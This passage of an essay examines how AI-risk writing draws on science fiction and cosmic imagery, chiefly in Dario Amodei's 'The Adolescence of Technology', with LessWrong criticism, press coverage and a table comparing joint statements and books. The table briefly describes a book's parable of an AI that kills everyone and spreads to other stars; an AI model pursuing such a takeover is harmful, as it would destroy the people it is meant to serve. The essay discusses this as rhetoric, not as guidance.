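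He gives no evidence that the language caused the change, and the same essay offers another explanation. AI could be worth trillions of dollars a year, which he says makes it hard to pass even simple rules. Governments also want to stay ahead of rival countries. Politicians might have lost interest in AI risk for these reasons even if everyone who warned about it had used sober language.

Amodei's own essay draws heavily on fiction. It opens with a scene from *Contact*, takes one section title from *2001: A Space Odyssey* and another from the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft, and refers to *Ender's Game* and *Black Mirror*. He lists uploaded minds among the possible sources of future risk, though in 2024 they were one of his two examples of science-fiction baggage. Near the end, he imagines the same test on "thousands of worlds", where one species after another learns to turn sand into machines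 that think.

### What makes his use different?

Amodei's essay and Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* differ most clearly in how much their arguments depend on the cosmic material. Bostrom's argument needs the stars because they are what is being wasted, whereas the aliens could be cut from Amodei's essay without changing its argument. Amodei uses space to show readers how serious the situation feels to him, not as evidence that AI is dangerous or as a measure of what could be lost.

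His image also requires less of the reader. Many people have seen *Contact*, or can follow the scene without having seen it, and they don't have to want to become software or live near another star. He pairs the image with modest proposals, favouring limited rules now, such as transparency requirements, and stronger ones only if better evidence of danger appears. In 2023, he objected to dramatic language combined with drastic demands.

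But the image of adolescence brings in an assumption of its own, as Amodei accused science fiction of doing. Adolescence happens to everyone and can't be skipped. Amodei calls the arrival of powerful AI a "rite of passage" that is "inevitable", and the thousands of worlds make it seem like a stage every intelligent species must go through. A reader who accepts the image may be less likely to ask whether humanity could decide not to build such systems. Amodei does argue separately that stopping is unrealistic, because the recipe is simple and rival companies or countries would carry on, but that argument should be judged apart from the metaphor.

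The ending also sounds more religious than his own rules suggest. He writes that the outcome will depend on "our spirit and our soul", and takes hope from humanity's habit of finding strength at the last minute. In the discussion of *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a LessWrong post, this optimism is compared to the luck of Inspector Clouseau and Buffy the Vampire Slayer. An observer selection effect also creates a logical problem, because any species that looks back on its history will find that it survived every danger so far, however close it came to dying out.

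Another objection in the LessWrong discussion concerns substance. Amodei says that pessimists simply assume an AI will pursue a single goal relentlessly, but a commenter replies that pessimists argue for this conclusion at length. If so, calling them quasi-religious could, like calling them science-fiction fans, give readers a reason to ignore an argument without examining it.

The press coverage gives little sign that the aliens helped or harmed the essay. The Irish Times' *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026) led with the warning. In *Fortune*, Kahn recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Quartz compared it to a threat assessment and counted twelve uses of the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter", Amodei's description of millions of AI systems working together. The reporter seems to have found that image, which comes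 from national security, more useful than the astronomical one.

Amodei also opened a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, with a story, comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the very slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. The comparison has nothing to do with space, and it explains the specific problem that AI may change faster than governments can respond. Amodei is evidently willing to use fiction, but he avoids asking readers to imagine living in it.

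### Which public texts mention the cosmos?

Amodei also signed two short public texts that don't appeal to the cosmos. The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published one of them in May 2023, a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Tegmark signed it too, although he had written a chapter about the galaxies that would stay empty if humanity went extinct.

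The other was "Pacing the Frontier", the letter from employees of AI companies, released on 28 July 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. There were 1,324 signatories when Willison (2026) wrote about the letter a few days after its publication. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In January, Amodei had called the idea of substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable".

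In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, TheZvi called an open letter by frontier lab employees the most important in years and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. The letter begins with the possibility of "a dramatically better future", then turns to the companies' belief that they may be close to automating AI research.

The table compares these texts with four longer ones.

| Text | Use of the cosmos | What it is for |
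|---|---|---|
| One-sentence extinction statement (2023) | None | Asks for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) | Parables about aliens, and an AI that spreads to other stars after killing everyone | Calls for an international ban on building superintelligence |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) | Opening scene and closing image | Argues for limited rules and controls on chip exports |
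| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | None | Summarises evidence for governments |
| SpaceX's share-sale filing (2026) | Central to the company's stated mission | Seeks investment |
| "Pacing the Frontier" (July 2026) | None in its opening or its main request | Asks for the means to slow AI development if necessary |

The texts that needed many people's agreement leave out the cosmos, while those by one or two authors, or by a single company, are freer to include it. The people drafting joint statements may have thought that mentioning it would lose them support, but they also had other reasons to leave it out. A one-sentence statement has to omit nearly everything, including how AI might kill people. Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* to review the evidence, and there is no evidence about what AI will do in other galaxies.

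The comparison also can't show that the short texts succeeded because they left out space. By July 2026 AI systems were far more capable than they had been in 2023, and the companies were openly discussing automated research. Employees might have signed a letter even if it had included a paragraph about the stars. Longtermism's reputation had also suffered for reasons unrelated to its arguments. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was one of longtermism's largest donors, collapsed in November 2022 amid a huge fraud, which gave any campaign a reason to avoid the word.

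*Superintelligence*, *Life 3.0* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* all contain cosmic material and were all best-sellers, which seems to be evidence to the contrary. But people buy a book because it interests them, and they don't have to agree with all of it. A chapter on black-hole power stations can attract readers who like physics, and others can skip it, whereas people who sign a statement have to accept every word.

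An idea can also influence texts that never mention it. Torres points out that Bostrom's institute at Oxford received large sums from Musk and from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. If arguments about the size of the future helped persuade even a few donors like them, those arguments may have helped fund research that later convinced people who have never thought about other galaxies.
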